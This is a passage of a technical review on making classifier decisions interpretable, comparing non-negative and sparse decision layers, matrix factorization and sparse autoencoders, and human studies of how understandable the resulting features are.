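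Hu and colleagues call a prediction certain if the two leading classes differ significantly across 20 sampled sets of logits. They then measure the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. For BNDL with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, that share was 77.66%. Calling every prediction certain would give a score equal to BNDL's accuracy, 77.01%, so the uncertainty estimates add less than a percentage point by this measure.

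The ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 75.33%. BNDL's gain of 1.7 points is smaller than the spread between the dense ResNet-50 baselines in the work on sparse layers, which ranged from 74.03% to 76.1%.

### Where the zeros come from

Hu and colleagues attribute BNDL's sparsity partly to the gamma prior. For a single best estimate, the prior does act as a penalty on size. BNDL trains a distribution, though, and the KL term behaves differently. For one weight with a Gamma(1,1) prior, their formula becomes

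$$\frac{\gamma}{k} - \ln\lambda + \ln k + \lambda\,\Gamma\!\left(1+\tfrac1k\right) - \gamma - 1, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577 .$$

For any fixed $k$, this term is lowest when $\lambda\,\Gamma(1+1/k) = 1$, which is when the weight has a mean of 1. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $-\ln\lambda$ grows without limit, so a program needs to keep $\lambda$ above a small floor to compute the term. Because the term pulls weights towards 1 and away from zero, the zeros have to come from the ReLU and from a threshold, $w' = \operatorname{ReLU}(w - \alpha)$, which removes every weight below a chosen constant $\alpha$.

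Hu and colleagues froze a trained network, trained only BNDL on top of it, and raised $\alpha$ to measure how accuracy changes with sparsity. On ImageNet, accuracy was still 75.7% with 0.24% of the weights non-zero, or about five weights per class if the layer has 2,048 features.

This is surprisingly good, since *Take 5* reports only 58.0% for five frozen features per class, and QPM reached 74.2% after retraining the whole network. The likely reason is $f_\lambda$, the part of BNDL between the frozen features and the sparse weights. It can mix all the frozen features into new ones, much like the adapter in DINO-QPM.

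In the extreme case, $f_\lambda$ could do the whole classification. It could compute the 1,000 logits of the original dense layer and add a large constant to keep them positive, while $\Phi$ gives each class a weight of 1 on its own logit. Apart from the noise, the predictions would be exactly those of the dense network. The share of non-zero weights would be only $1/2048$, or about 0.0005, because the count excludes the weights of $f_\lambda$. Each class would then be explained by a single feature that is a sum over everything the network detects. Nothing suggests that BNDL goes that far, but the sparsity of $\Phi$ doesn't rule it out.

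### Non-negativity without the rest of BNDL

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, BNDL raised SEPIN@1 from 1.50 to 2.59 (again multiplied by 100). Unlike in NCL, the average over all features also rose, from 0.23 to 0.44. These figures compare the full BNDL method with an ordinary network.

On CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues also trained ResNet-NMF, a ResNet-18 with non-negative features and weights but without the Bayesian parts. The table includes BM, a Bayesian method that treats the class probabilities as uncertain and doesn't require non-negativity.

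| Network | SEPIN@1 | SEPIN@10 | SEPIN@100 | SEPIN@1000 | SEPIN@all | Accuracy (%) | Share of non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.17 | 2.40 | 1.79 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 74.62 | 0.97 |
| BM | 3.19 | 2.53 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 75.81 | – |
| ResNet-NMF | 3.21 | 2.95 | 1.87 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 76.73 | 0.23 |
| BNDL | 3.91 | 3.43 | 2.77 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 79.82 | 0.12 |

Non-negativity alone raised SEPIN@1 by 0.04, which is within the reported error of 0.06 for the ordinary network. SEPIN@10 rose from 2.40 to 2.95, about half of BNDL's improvement. This gain was concentrated in the features ranked 2 to 10. Their average, calculated from the SEPIN averages, rose from 2.31 to 2.92, while the average for features ranked 11 to 100 stayed at about 1.7. Over all features, non-negativity accounts for 0.02 of BNDL's gain of 0.48.

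Some of the SEPIN values can't be right. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 features, so SEPIN@1000 must be the average over all 512 and equal SEPIN@all. It does for the ordinary network and BNDL, but not for BM or ResNet-NMF. BM's value also rises from 1.17 at 100 features to 1.28 at 1,000, but an average that adds features in descending order can't rise. If BM and ResNet-NMF had more features than the other networks, the rows wouldn't be comparable. The discrepancies of up to 0.1 are too small to erase BNDL's lead but larger than the 0.04 gap between ResNet-NMF and the ordinary network at SEPIN@1.

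Non-negativity made the layer much sparser but barely changed the distinct information per feature. It cut the share of non-zero weights from 0.97 to 0.23, most of the way to BNDL's 0.12. A weight that comes out of a ReLU is exactly zero whenever its underlying parameter is negative, and the parameter then receives no gradient that could make it positive.

BNDL differs from ResNet-NMF in its noise, its prior and the networks that set the features' distributions, and Hu and colleagues don't test these separately. The noise may matter because it penalizes cancellation between classes, which neither non-negativity nor the ordinary loss does. Suppose an image has fur 1 and snow 5, and each feature fluctuates independently by 10% of its value. In the mixed layer with non-negative weights, husky has the logit $z_1 = 6$ and wolf has $z_2 = 5$, so the difference is 1 with a standard deviation of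 0.78. With a separate feature for fur, the difference is still 1, but the standard deviation is 0.1. BNDL can reduce the noise by raising $k$, but the KL term contains $\ln k$ and penalizes this precision. BM is not a test of this idea, because its uncertainty is in the class probabilities and not in the features.

Hu and colleagues also show heatmaps. In a photograph of a candle, LIME highlights part of the candle for a BNDL feature and a cake for a ResNet-50 feature. Grad-CAM maps for Saint Bernards cover only the dog with BNDL, but include the ground or a person with the ordinary network. These are illustrations, since the paper doesn't score the maps or count how often BNDL's are better. For each image, the researchers display the feature with the largest weight for the correct class. In a layer with few weights per class, that feature may well detect the class, and its map will then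 look right even if the feature combines several cues.

### Scoring sheets made of image patches

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues) uses non-negative weights so that a reader can treat the decision layer as a scoring sheet. Its features, called prototypes, each stand for a kind of image patch. At every image position, a softmax over the prototypes pushes the network to assign the patch to one of them. The presence $p_i$ of prototype $i$ is its highest softmax value anywhere in the image, between 0 and 1. The score of class $c$ is $s_c = \sum_i w_{ci}\,p_i$. Since no weight is negative, the presence of a prototype cannot lower the score of any class.

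Nauta and colleagues illustrate mixing with a drawing that counts as happy if it contains a sun or a dog. A classifier could learn a single prototype for both, because both lead to the same label. Non-negativity wouldn't prevent this. They instead pretrain the prototypes without labels, by altering each image in two ways and rewarding the network if the same patch gets the same prototype both times. A second loss makes sure that every prototype appears somewhere in each batch of images. They then train the decision layer and the prototypes together on the labels.

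During that training, they apply the softmax to $\ln(s_c^2 + 1)$ instead of $s_c$. The probabilities are then

$$p(c) = \frac{s_c^2 + 1}{\sum_{c'} (s_{c'}^2 + 1)} ,$$

so adding the same amount to every score no longer leaves them unchanged. With two classes, scores of 3 and 0 give the first class a probability of 91%, but scores of 6 and 3 give it only 79%. Training therefore has a reason to remove weights that raise the wrong classes, and non-negativity becomes a real constraint.

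On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt backbone reached 84.3% accuracy using 495 prototypes, with 99.3% of its decision weights at zero. An image contained on average four prototypes that counted towards the predicted class. A score near zero for every class means that the image contains nothing familiar. A PIP-Net trained on cat and dog photographs, with thresholds set to accept 95% of the images in that dataset, accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

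Nauta and colleagues measured mixing using annotated parts of the birds, such as eyes and wings. They took the ten patches that best matched each prototype and defined purity as the fraction that contained the centre of the same part. Purity on test images was 0.93 with ConvNeXt and 0.65 with a ResNet-50. ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype classifier, scored 0.46 with a ResNet, so changing the backbone made a bigger difference than changing the method. The ConvNeXt prototypes had a purity of 0.60 before any training on labels, so learning to classify made them purer.

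Purity comes closer to measuring separation than class consistency or SEPIN, because it compares features with human annotations. A purity score based on ten patches per prototype can still miss a second, weaker trigger. For ordinary objects from 158 ImageNet classes, Nauta and colleagues therefore used every patch in which a prototype was clearly present, and purity was 92%. Accuracy was 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt. They didn't train a version that allowed negative weights, so the high purity can't be attributed to non-negativity. The pretraining on patches is at least as plausible a cause.

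Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, keep the backbone frozen and learn a rotation of its feature maps. With ordinary average pooling, a rotation would achieve nothing, because the decision weights could undo it. InfoDisent instead reduces each rotated map $K$ to its two most extreme values:

$$\max(\operatorname{ReLU}(K)) - \max(\operatorname{ReLU}(-K)) .$$

This makes the choice of axes matter. If fur and snow appear in different places, a map of fur + snow passes on only the stronger of the two, and later subtraction can't recover the other. Keeping them in separate maps therefore helps a network that needs both, at least when a rotation can separate them.

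InfoDisent's decision weights are non-negative, which Struski and colleagues describe as allowing only positive reasoning. But the pooled features can be negative, so contributions can still cancel. On ImageNet, InfoDisent lowered the accuracy of three transformers from 81.1% to 79.2%, from 83.4% to 81.4% and from 83.4% to 83.3%. *EPIC*, by Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, avoids this loss by learning an invertible matrix for the feature maps and multiplying the decision weights by its inverse. This leaves every logit unchanged and needs no constraint on signs.

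Non-negative weights didn't make InfoDisent's explanations short. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) shows an ImageNet photograph for which 21 of InfoDisent's 768 prototypes were strongly active and the other 747 were weakly active. The top four prototypes contributed only 30% of the class score.

SIDE adds the missing sparsity. It expands the frozen features into a larger set of prototypes and passes the decision weights through a ReLU. After a first round of training, it keeps only the largest weights and trains the layer again. On ImageNet, it used fewer than nine prototypes per prediction on average and was more accurate than InfoDisent with the same backbone. On photographs of birds, cars and dogs, its accuracy was within 0.7 points of InfoDisent's, and its explanations used fewer prototypes by a factor of more than 300. In one example, the Chihuahua, Basenji and Pembroke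 classes share a prototype for large pointed ears.

SIDE also replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, $1/(1 + e^{-s_c})$, so adding the same constant to every score changes the predictions. A sigmoid gives a probability below one half only if the score is negative. Dubovik and colleagues' printed formula has no bias and no negative weights, so SIDE can reject a class only through prototypes with negative values. Each prototype can then take positive or negative values, but the patches that activate it most strongly illustrate only the positive ones.

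## Factoring the features of an already trained network

Retraining a classifier under new constraints produces a different classifier, which is little help to someone who wants to understand the one already in use. One can instead leave its weights alone and describe its features in terms of new directions. For each input, write the feature vector as

$$z = \sum_j a_j d_j + r, \qquad a_j \ge 0 .$$

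Each direction $d_j$ is a fixed list of $D$ numbers, $a_j$ is the amount of it in this input, and the residual $r$ is whatever the sum misses. Researchers usually call the directions concepts, whether or not they match anything a person would recognize. If $w_c$ is the list of weights for class $c$, substituting the sum into the decision layer gives

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j a_j\,(w_c^\top d_j) + w_c^\top r .$$

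Concept $j$ therefore has weight $w_c^\top d_j$. This weight can be negative, so contributions can still cancel even though the amounts are all non-negative. The last term is the part of the logit that the concepts don't explain.

### Concepts from matrix factorization

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, find the directions with NMF. They take training images of one class and collect the feature vector at every image position, just before the network averages over positions. They stack these vectors as the rows of a non-negative matrix and approximate it by a matrix of amounts times a matrix of directions. For a new image, they keep the directions fixed and solve only for the amounts. Averaging and the decision layer are both linear, so each direction, or concept, has the same weight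 in every image. A concept's amounts at the different positions form a heatmap.

This can unmix the fur-and-snow layer, in which $z_1 = \text{fur} + \text{snow}$, $z_2 = \text{snow}$, and husky has the weights $1$ and $-1$. A position on the coat has features proportional to $(1, 0)$, and a position on the snow has features proportional to $(1, 1)$. With these two vectors as directions, the husky weights become $1$ for fur and $1 - 1 = 0$ for snow, which correctly describes the decision.

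However, NMF can just as well return other directions. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(t, 1)$ fit the features exactly for any $t$ between 0 and 1, with amounts $\text{fur} + (1-t)\,\text{snow}$ and $\text{snow}$. The table shows three of these solutions for the image with fur 1 and snow 2.

| Second direction | Amount of first concept | Contribution of first concept | Contribution of second concept |
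|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the original mixed layer. Every row satisfies the non-negativity constraint and has no error, but the last row is the only one in which a snowy position needs just one concept. Requiring sparse amounts would therefore select the unmixed solution. This works because fur and snow occupy different positions. Sparsity would not separate the colour of a coat from its texture, because those always occur at the same positions.

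Zhang and colleagues measured the residual's effect by replacing the features of two ResNet-50s, one for ImageNet and one for birds, with their reconstructions. With 30 or more concepts per class, accuracy fell by 2–5%. They considered only five candidate classes per image, which makes the task easier than choosing among 1,000. Principal component analysis, which allows negative entries, preserved the predictions slightly better than NMF, and the gap grew with the number of concepts. Both methods minimize the error in the features rather than in the logits, so even a small residual can noticeably change the logits if it lies along a direction with large weights.

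*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) applies NMF to image crops instead of single positions. It uses all images that the classifier assigned to a class, including images it misclassified. For example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two concepts that most influenced this prediction were dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling.

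CRAFT can also factor earlier layers. The rest of the network is then non-linear and a concept no longer has a fixed weight, so Fel and colleagues measure its influence with a total Sobol index. They multiply each amount by an independent random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and record the resulting output $Y$. The index for concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_j,\, j \ne i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} ,$$

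the share of the variation that remains, on average, when only $M_i$ still varies. If the rest of the network is just the decision layer and concept $i$ contributes $q_i$ to the logit, the index reduces to $q_i^2 / \sum_j q_j^2$. The sign disappears, so a concept that lowers the score counts as much as one that raises it. In the table above, the index of the second concept would be 31%, 20% or 0%, depending on which exact factorization the algorithm happened to reach. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorization is generally not unique.

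They also warn that a classifier gradually blends the concepts of a class as it nears its output. When a concept looks incoherent, they take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factor those crops' activations at an earlier layer. If a network has merged a husky's ears and coat into one direction before the decision layer, no factorization of the final features can separate them.

### Sparse autoencoders

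NMF normally uses fewer directions than there are features, and both teams fit a new set for each class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually learns more directions than features and shares them across classes, which suits a network that stores its factors in superposition. It computes

$$a = \sigma(Ez + e), \qquad \hat z = d_0 + \sum_j a_j d_j ,$$

where the matrix $E$ and the constants $e$ form the encoder, and the directions $d_j$ and the constant $d_0$ form the decoder. In the original design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU and training minimizes

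$$\|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss and the second penalizes activity. The directions have a fixed length so that training can't reduce the penalty by rescaling them. A top-$k$ SAE drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest amounts for each input, setting the rest to zero. The formula for the logit still holds, with $w_c^\top d_0$ added to the bias.

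Klindt and colleagues propose sparse coding as the step that follows recovery up to a linear map, because it can find more factors than there are features. Conditions for this come from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Suppose that all directions have length one and that no two have a cosine similarity above $\mu$ in magnitude. If at most $K$ are active at once, the amounts are unique whenever

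$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K - 1} .$$

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends this condition to a similarity measure that accounts for the network's activations. The ordinary version is strict. With 768 features and eight times as many directions, some pair of directions must have a similarity of at least 0.034, so uniqueness is guaranteed only for codes with at most 15 active entries. Sparse codes with many more active entries are often still unique. But the condition assumes that the directions are already right, and doesn't show that training finds them.

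Factoring a trained network's features also doesn't require non-negative amounts. Hu, Cao and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs with and without negative amounts on activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B for Wikipedia text. For JumpReLU, which sets every amount below a learned threshold to zero, adding a second threshold for negative amounts raised the explained variation from 94.9% to 97.3%. For top-$k$ SAEs with 50 active entries, allowing negative amounts lowered it from 88.7% to 88.1%. A non-negative SAE can imitate a signed entry with two opposite directions, so the main drawback of the sign constraint is probably that these pairs take up extra dictionary space.

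### Explaining the reconstruction instead

If the residual carries part of the decision, one option is to discard it. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a top-$k$ SAE into a frozen image classifier and passes only the reconstruction to the later layers. The classifier is a B-cos network, in which each layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W(x)$ that depends on that input. A chain of such layers has the same form, so each logit is an exact sum of concept contributions even if the SAE is far from the output. The SAEs had 8,192 or 16,384 entries, with 8 to 32 active at each image position.

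ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3%. The consistency score compares the regions that activate a concept in different images, using representations from another network, DINOv2. A random concept scores zero. For a late block of a DenseNet, the score rose from 0.11 for the original channels to 0.39 for the SAE entries.

They used the shared dictionary to examine a basketball photograph that the network labelled "volleyball". Entries for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, and each class had one further entry that contributed to it alone. These contributions add up exactly only for the image being examined. The matrix depends on which concepts are present, so removing one concept changes the contributions of the others, which can't happen in an ordinary decision layer.

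Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, use a different method to keep the reconstruction close to the decision. Their ClassifSAE is trained to reproduce the language model's predicted label from a small subset of its entries, with a penalty on entries that are active in more than 10% of sentences. They tested it on seven language models and four tasks, such as sorting news by topic, using 20 concepts each time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reconstruction led to the original label in 88.9% of cases with an ordinary top-$k$ SAE and in 96.4% with ClassifSAE.

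Le Bail and colleagues also scored how similar in meaning the sentences that activate the same concept are, compared with random pairs. With Llama, ClassifSAE raised this score from 0.07 to 0.37. They report that it beat every other method for every model and task, but in their own averages for Llama, ConceptSHAP, an older method without an autoencoder, scored 0.39. Concepts that follow the topic labels also score higher, and ClassifSAE uses the predicted labels in training. Most concepts are probably narrower than a class, since each was active in only about 10% of sentences and the tasks have few classes.

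### Splitting neurons without any error

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoid the residual by dividing each neuron into parts that add up to it. A neuron's value before its ReLU is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. They find the inputs that activate the neuron most and record how much each term contributes to the sum. They then cluster these records, assuming that different concepts reach the neuron through different terms. Each cluster becomes a subunit, which receives the weights that matter most for that cluster. Weights that no cluster clearly dominates are divided equally among all the subunits.

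The table compares DUNE with other methods on DINOv2. Coherence measures how similar the network's activations are for the inputs that most activate an entry. The simulation score measures how well one concept, automatically assigned to describe an entry, predicts that entry's activity over all images. Accuracy is measured on ImageNet after replacing the features with their reconstruction. All values are scaled to 100.

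| Method | Coherence | Simulation score | Accuracy | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Principal components | 33.0 | 14.5 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| Standard SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| Top-$k$ SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2 | 88.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3 | 99.97 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
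| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |

Semi-NMF requires non-negative amounts but allows directions of either sign. The JumpReLU SAE reconstructed the features almost perfectly, but its entries were less coherent than the original neurons. The standard SAE, by contrast, lost more than half of the variation but only 6.7 points of accuracy, so much of what it lost was irrelevant to the classes.

DUNE's subunits are neither sparse nor non-negative, but they have the highest coherence and simulation scores in the table. This is evidence that using information about how the network computes a neuron can reduce mixing without either constraint. The coherence score may favour DUNE somewhat, because it forms its subunits by grouping inputs with similar activity inside the same network. Three vision-language models that judged the images directly ranked semi-NMF first and DUNE second.

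DUNE also works on each neuron separately, which limits how well it can explain a decision. In the fur-and-snow layer, it could divide $z_1$ into a fur part and a snow part. The image with fur 1 and snow 2 would then have contributions of 1 from fur, 2 from the snow part of $z_1$ and $-2$ from $z_2$. Each contribution would respond to one factor, but the reader would still have to notice that the last two both come from snow and cancel. Bağcı and colleagues mention such duplicates as a limitation and note that pruning them would make the reconstruction inexact.

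### Sentences with known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on controlled concepts in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 380,000 training sentences from a grammar that sets each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They trained several types of SAE on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they also trained probes, which are linear classifiers that learn a known concept from labelled activations.

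The SAE entries scored well on DCI disentanglement and poorly on DCI completeness. Most entries responded to one concept, but predicting a concept as well as possible usually took about ten entries. Probes identified the concepts substantially better than single SAE entries until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for.

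Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) made a more practical comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained classifiers on SAE entries and on ordinary activations for 113 datasets. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results, even when labels were scarce or noisy. This is evidence against the hope that SAE entries are a better starting point for new tasks. It is weaker evidence about mixing, because mixed features don't necessarily make a classifier less accurate.

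Mueller and colleagues then checked whether changing an entry that responds to one concept affects only that concept. They set the entry most correlated with a concept to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept. Selectivity is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on all unrelated concepts. For Pythia with nearly uncorrelated concepts, selectivity averaged 0.29 for a standard SAE and 0.84 for a top-$k$ SAE. Since the sum covers seven to nine unrelated concepts, such as "past tense" or "science", even 0.29 means the intended effect was at least twice the average unintended one. But the unintended effects were still substantial, and the disentanglement scores did not capture them.

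The logit formula suggests how this can happen. The encoder determines which inputs activate an entry, but the entry's effect on class $c$ is $w_c^\top d_j$, which depends on the decoder, so an entry can respond cleanly and still affect several classes. Changing two entries together produced almost perfectly additive effects. Effects always add in a linear layer, whether or not each entry affects a single class, so this result isn't evidence of separation.

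### Errors that sparsity introduces

Sparsity can also favour the wrong directions. Suppose every dog's features include a direction $g$, and a husky's also include a direction $h$, where $g$ and $h are perpendicular unit vectors. A husky's features are then $g + h$ and any other dog's are $g$. An SAE with the true directions needs two entries for a husky, "dog" and "husky", giving a penalty of 2. If it replaces $h$ with the direction of $g + h$, it needs only one entry for a husky, and the penalty falls to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the second dictionary has a lower training loss.

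The entry for "dog" no longer activates on huskies, because the more specific entry now includes what the "dog" entry contributed. Chanin and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In language models, they found entries that seemed to detect a word's first letter but failed to activate on some words with that letter, where a more specific entry was active instead.

In a decision layer, absorption leaves the logit correct but makes the explanation misleading. If a "dog" class has weight 1 along $g$ and 0 along $h$, the general entry contributes 1 to a poodle's score and nothing to a husky's. The husky's whole score comes from an entry that a reader would label "husky", which wrongly suggests that the classifier did not detect a dog.

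Non-negativity also prevents the SAE from merging fur and snow. If the SAE replaced the snow direction with the direction of fur plus snow, it would need a negative amount of fur to represent a snowy slope without animals. Non-negativity doesn't rule out a merged direction for husky and dog, because every husky is a dog and so no image would need a negative amount of dog. The outcome again depends on whether a combination of factors is missing from the data.

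A badly chosen $k$ causes a different error. Suppose that fur and snow have perpendicular directions, that each appears independently in half of the images, and that the SAE has two entries but may use only one per image ($k = 1$). With the true directions, it reconstructs images with one factor perfectly but misses one of the factors in images with both. Tilting each direction 22.5 degrees towards the other lowers the average squared error, over images with at least one factor, from 0.33 to 0.20, but both entries then mix fur and snow. *Sparse but Wrong* found such mixing only between correlated factors, but its $k$ was only slightly below the true number of active factors.

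If $k$ is too high, the constraint no longer rules out mixtures. For example, if two entries can be active, the directions $\text{fur} - 0.3\,\text{snow}$ and $\text{snow} - 0.3\,\text{fur}$ reconstruct every image exactly with non-negative amounts, but each amount depends on both factors. The right $k$ depends on how many factors are present, which presumably varies from one input to the next.

### Whether a second run finds the same concepts

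NMF algorithms generally stop at a local minimum, so different starting values can give different concepts. The concepts also depend on how many are requested. Zhang and colleagues point out that NMF finds a new set of directions when more are requested, while principal components analysis keeps the old ones and adds to them.

Bağcı and colleagues measured how repeatable SAEs are by training each type three times on the same data from different random weights and matching the directions between runs. The most repeatable type, which its designers had built for stability, reached an average similarity of 86.9%. DUNE reached 91.7%, but it has no random starting weights, and its repeated runs only test the clustering step. Principal components agreed perfectly between runs but were less coherent than the original neurons in the table, so a repeatable method can still return mixed directions.

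Disagreement between runs is also hard to interpret. If there are more factors than dictionary entries, two runs could both find real factors and still only partly overlap. If the dictionary is large enough for every factor and two runs disagree, at least one of them must have missed some.

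## Tests with people and by intervention

Class consistency and SEPIN are computed from activations and labels. They can establish that a feature favours one class or carries information that other features lack, but not that a person who reads the explanation will understand the model, because neither formula depends on what that person sees or concludes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) therefore uses human judgement as the standard for checking a numerical index.

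One way to test an explanation is to ask people to predict the model's decisions from it. Another is to change a feature, or whatever the feature supposedly detects, and check whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. An explanation that passes one test may fail the other. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) distinguishes explanations of what activates a neuron from explanations of what the neuron does to the output, and notes that the two need different evaluation methods.

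### Guessing what the model will choose

Wong and colleagues showed paid online annotators five features of an ImageNet class without naming the class. Each feature came with its weight, on a scale up to 100, and a synthesized picture of what activates it. The annotators then chose which of three photographs best matched the hidden class. The right answer was the photograph the model gave the highest probability for that class, regardless of what the photograph showed.

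For each decision layer, the researchers used 100 classes, with ten tasks per class and five annotators per task. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Random guessing would be correct 33.33% of the time.

| Photograph the model rated highest | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.61 | 63.02 |
| From the hidden class | 44.02 | 72.22 |
| From another class | 30.64 | 57.33 |

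The last row matters most. Annotators shown the sparse layer's features often chose the photograph the model scored highest, even when it showed a different kind of object, so they weren't just recognizing the class.

The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five were a fair sample of the decision. For the dense layer, the researchers drew five at random from all features whose weight was at least 5% of the largest, probably a much longer list. Showing the five largest features might have narrowed the gap, although the top-feature test suggests that these also summarize a dense layer poorly. The network had also been trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, which makes the synthesized pictures easier to read, so annotators might do worse with an ordinary network.

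The result shows that a few features convey a sparse layer's behaviour better than a dense layer's, but not that each feature has one meaning. Suppose one of the pictures blends fur and snow, and the photograph the model scores highest is a husky in snow. The annotator will probably choose correctly because the feature is mixed and its picture shows both fur and snow.

Another experiment by Wong and colleagues comes closer to testing for mixing. They took 1,000 pairs of classes, such as marimbas and ice lollies, that share a heavily weighted feature, and showed annotators the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most. The annotators had to decide whether all six photographs shared a pattern and, if so, describe it. If a feature responds to white wings in one class and striped backs in another, annotators should often find no shared pattern.

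Annotators found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. Both layers use the same features, so this is some evidence that fitting a sparse layer selects features with a more consistent meaning. But the pattern people notice may not be what triggers the feature. For example, people shown six brightly coloured objects may notice the colour when the feature responds to stripes.

### Neurons compared with non-negative directions

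Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct human evidence on non-negativity in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, which compares neurons with directions found by CRAFT, the NMF method for image crops. For each of 80 neurons in a network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, factored the layer's activations into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

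In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron or direction and nine that barely activate it. They then chose which of two new images also activates it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with directions. The researchers recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who met their criteria.

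In the first experiment, participants could sometimes answer correctly without finding the pattern. For example, if all the strongly activating images showed fish and all the others showed dogs, they only had to choose the fish. The later experiments therefore used weakly activating images from similar categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | Similar categories | Participants | Neurons | NMF directions |
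|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 133 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 130 | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 129 | 77.1 | 81.5 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The largest is 8.9 points, a drop in the error rate from 23.8% to 14.9%. Scores for NMF directions also rose with layer depth, while scores for neurons showed no reliable trend. This is encouraging for decision layers, which come last. The directions affected the networks' outputs at least as much as the neurons did, so choosing irrelevant directions doesn't explain why the task was easier.

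However, Colin and colleagues tested only the dominant direction out of every ten, and the other nine might be less coherent. After looking through the trials, they also concluded that matching the categories had only partly solved the problem. A class detector that combines several cues would still score well on the task, as it would on class consistency.

The study also doesn't separate the effect of non-negativity from the effect of choosing new directions, because it includes no directions with both positive and negative entries. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet are harder to interpret than principal components, which are neither sparse nor non-negative. At least part of the gain may therefore come from no longer looking at single neurons.

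### Pointing and describing

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with tests that ask people to choose between two images. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Evidently, participants could rule out one image by working out what the feature was not.

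This weakens the comparison of neurons with NMF directions, because elimination might be easier for one than for the other. But the gap for ResNet-50 grew when the categories were similar, so elimination by category is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The 2026 study used two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong image. Participants saw a synthesized picture of what activates a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it is active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The features came from top-$k$ SAEs trained on six vision transformers. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three features that mattered most to the prediction. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

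ViT-S and ViT-B were trained with class labels, CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone. In the table, chance level is 50 for the pointing score and 0.19 for plausibility. Plausibility measures how well a description matches the image regions that activate the feature. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions are, and confidence is the participants' own rating out of five.

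| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Each SAE kept the same number of active entries, but the pointing scores ranged from 71 to 86. Sparsity therefore doesn't make every network's features equally understandable. The study didn't test the networks' original neurons, so we can't use it to measure how much the SAEs helped.

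Networks whose features were active in small, confined regions scored higher on both tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for pointing. A confined region gives people something definite to point at, but the feature may still have more than one meaning.

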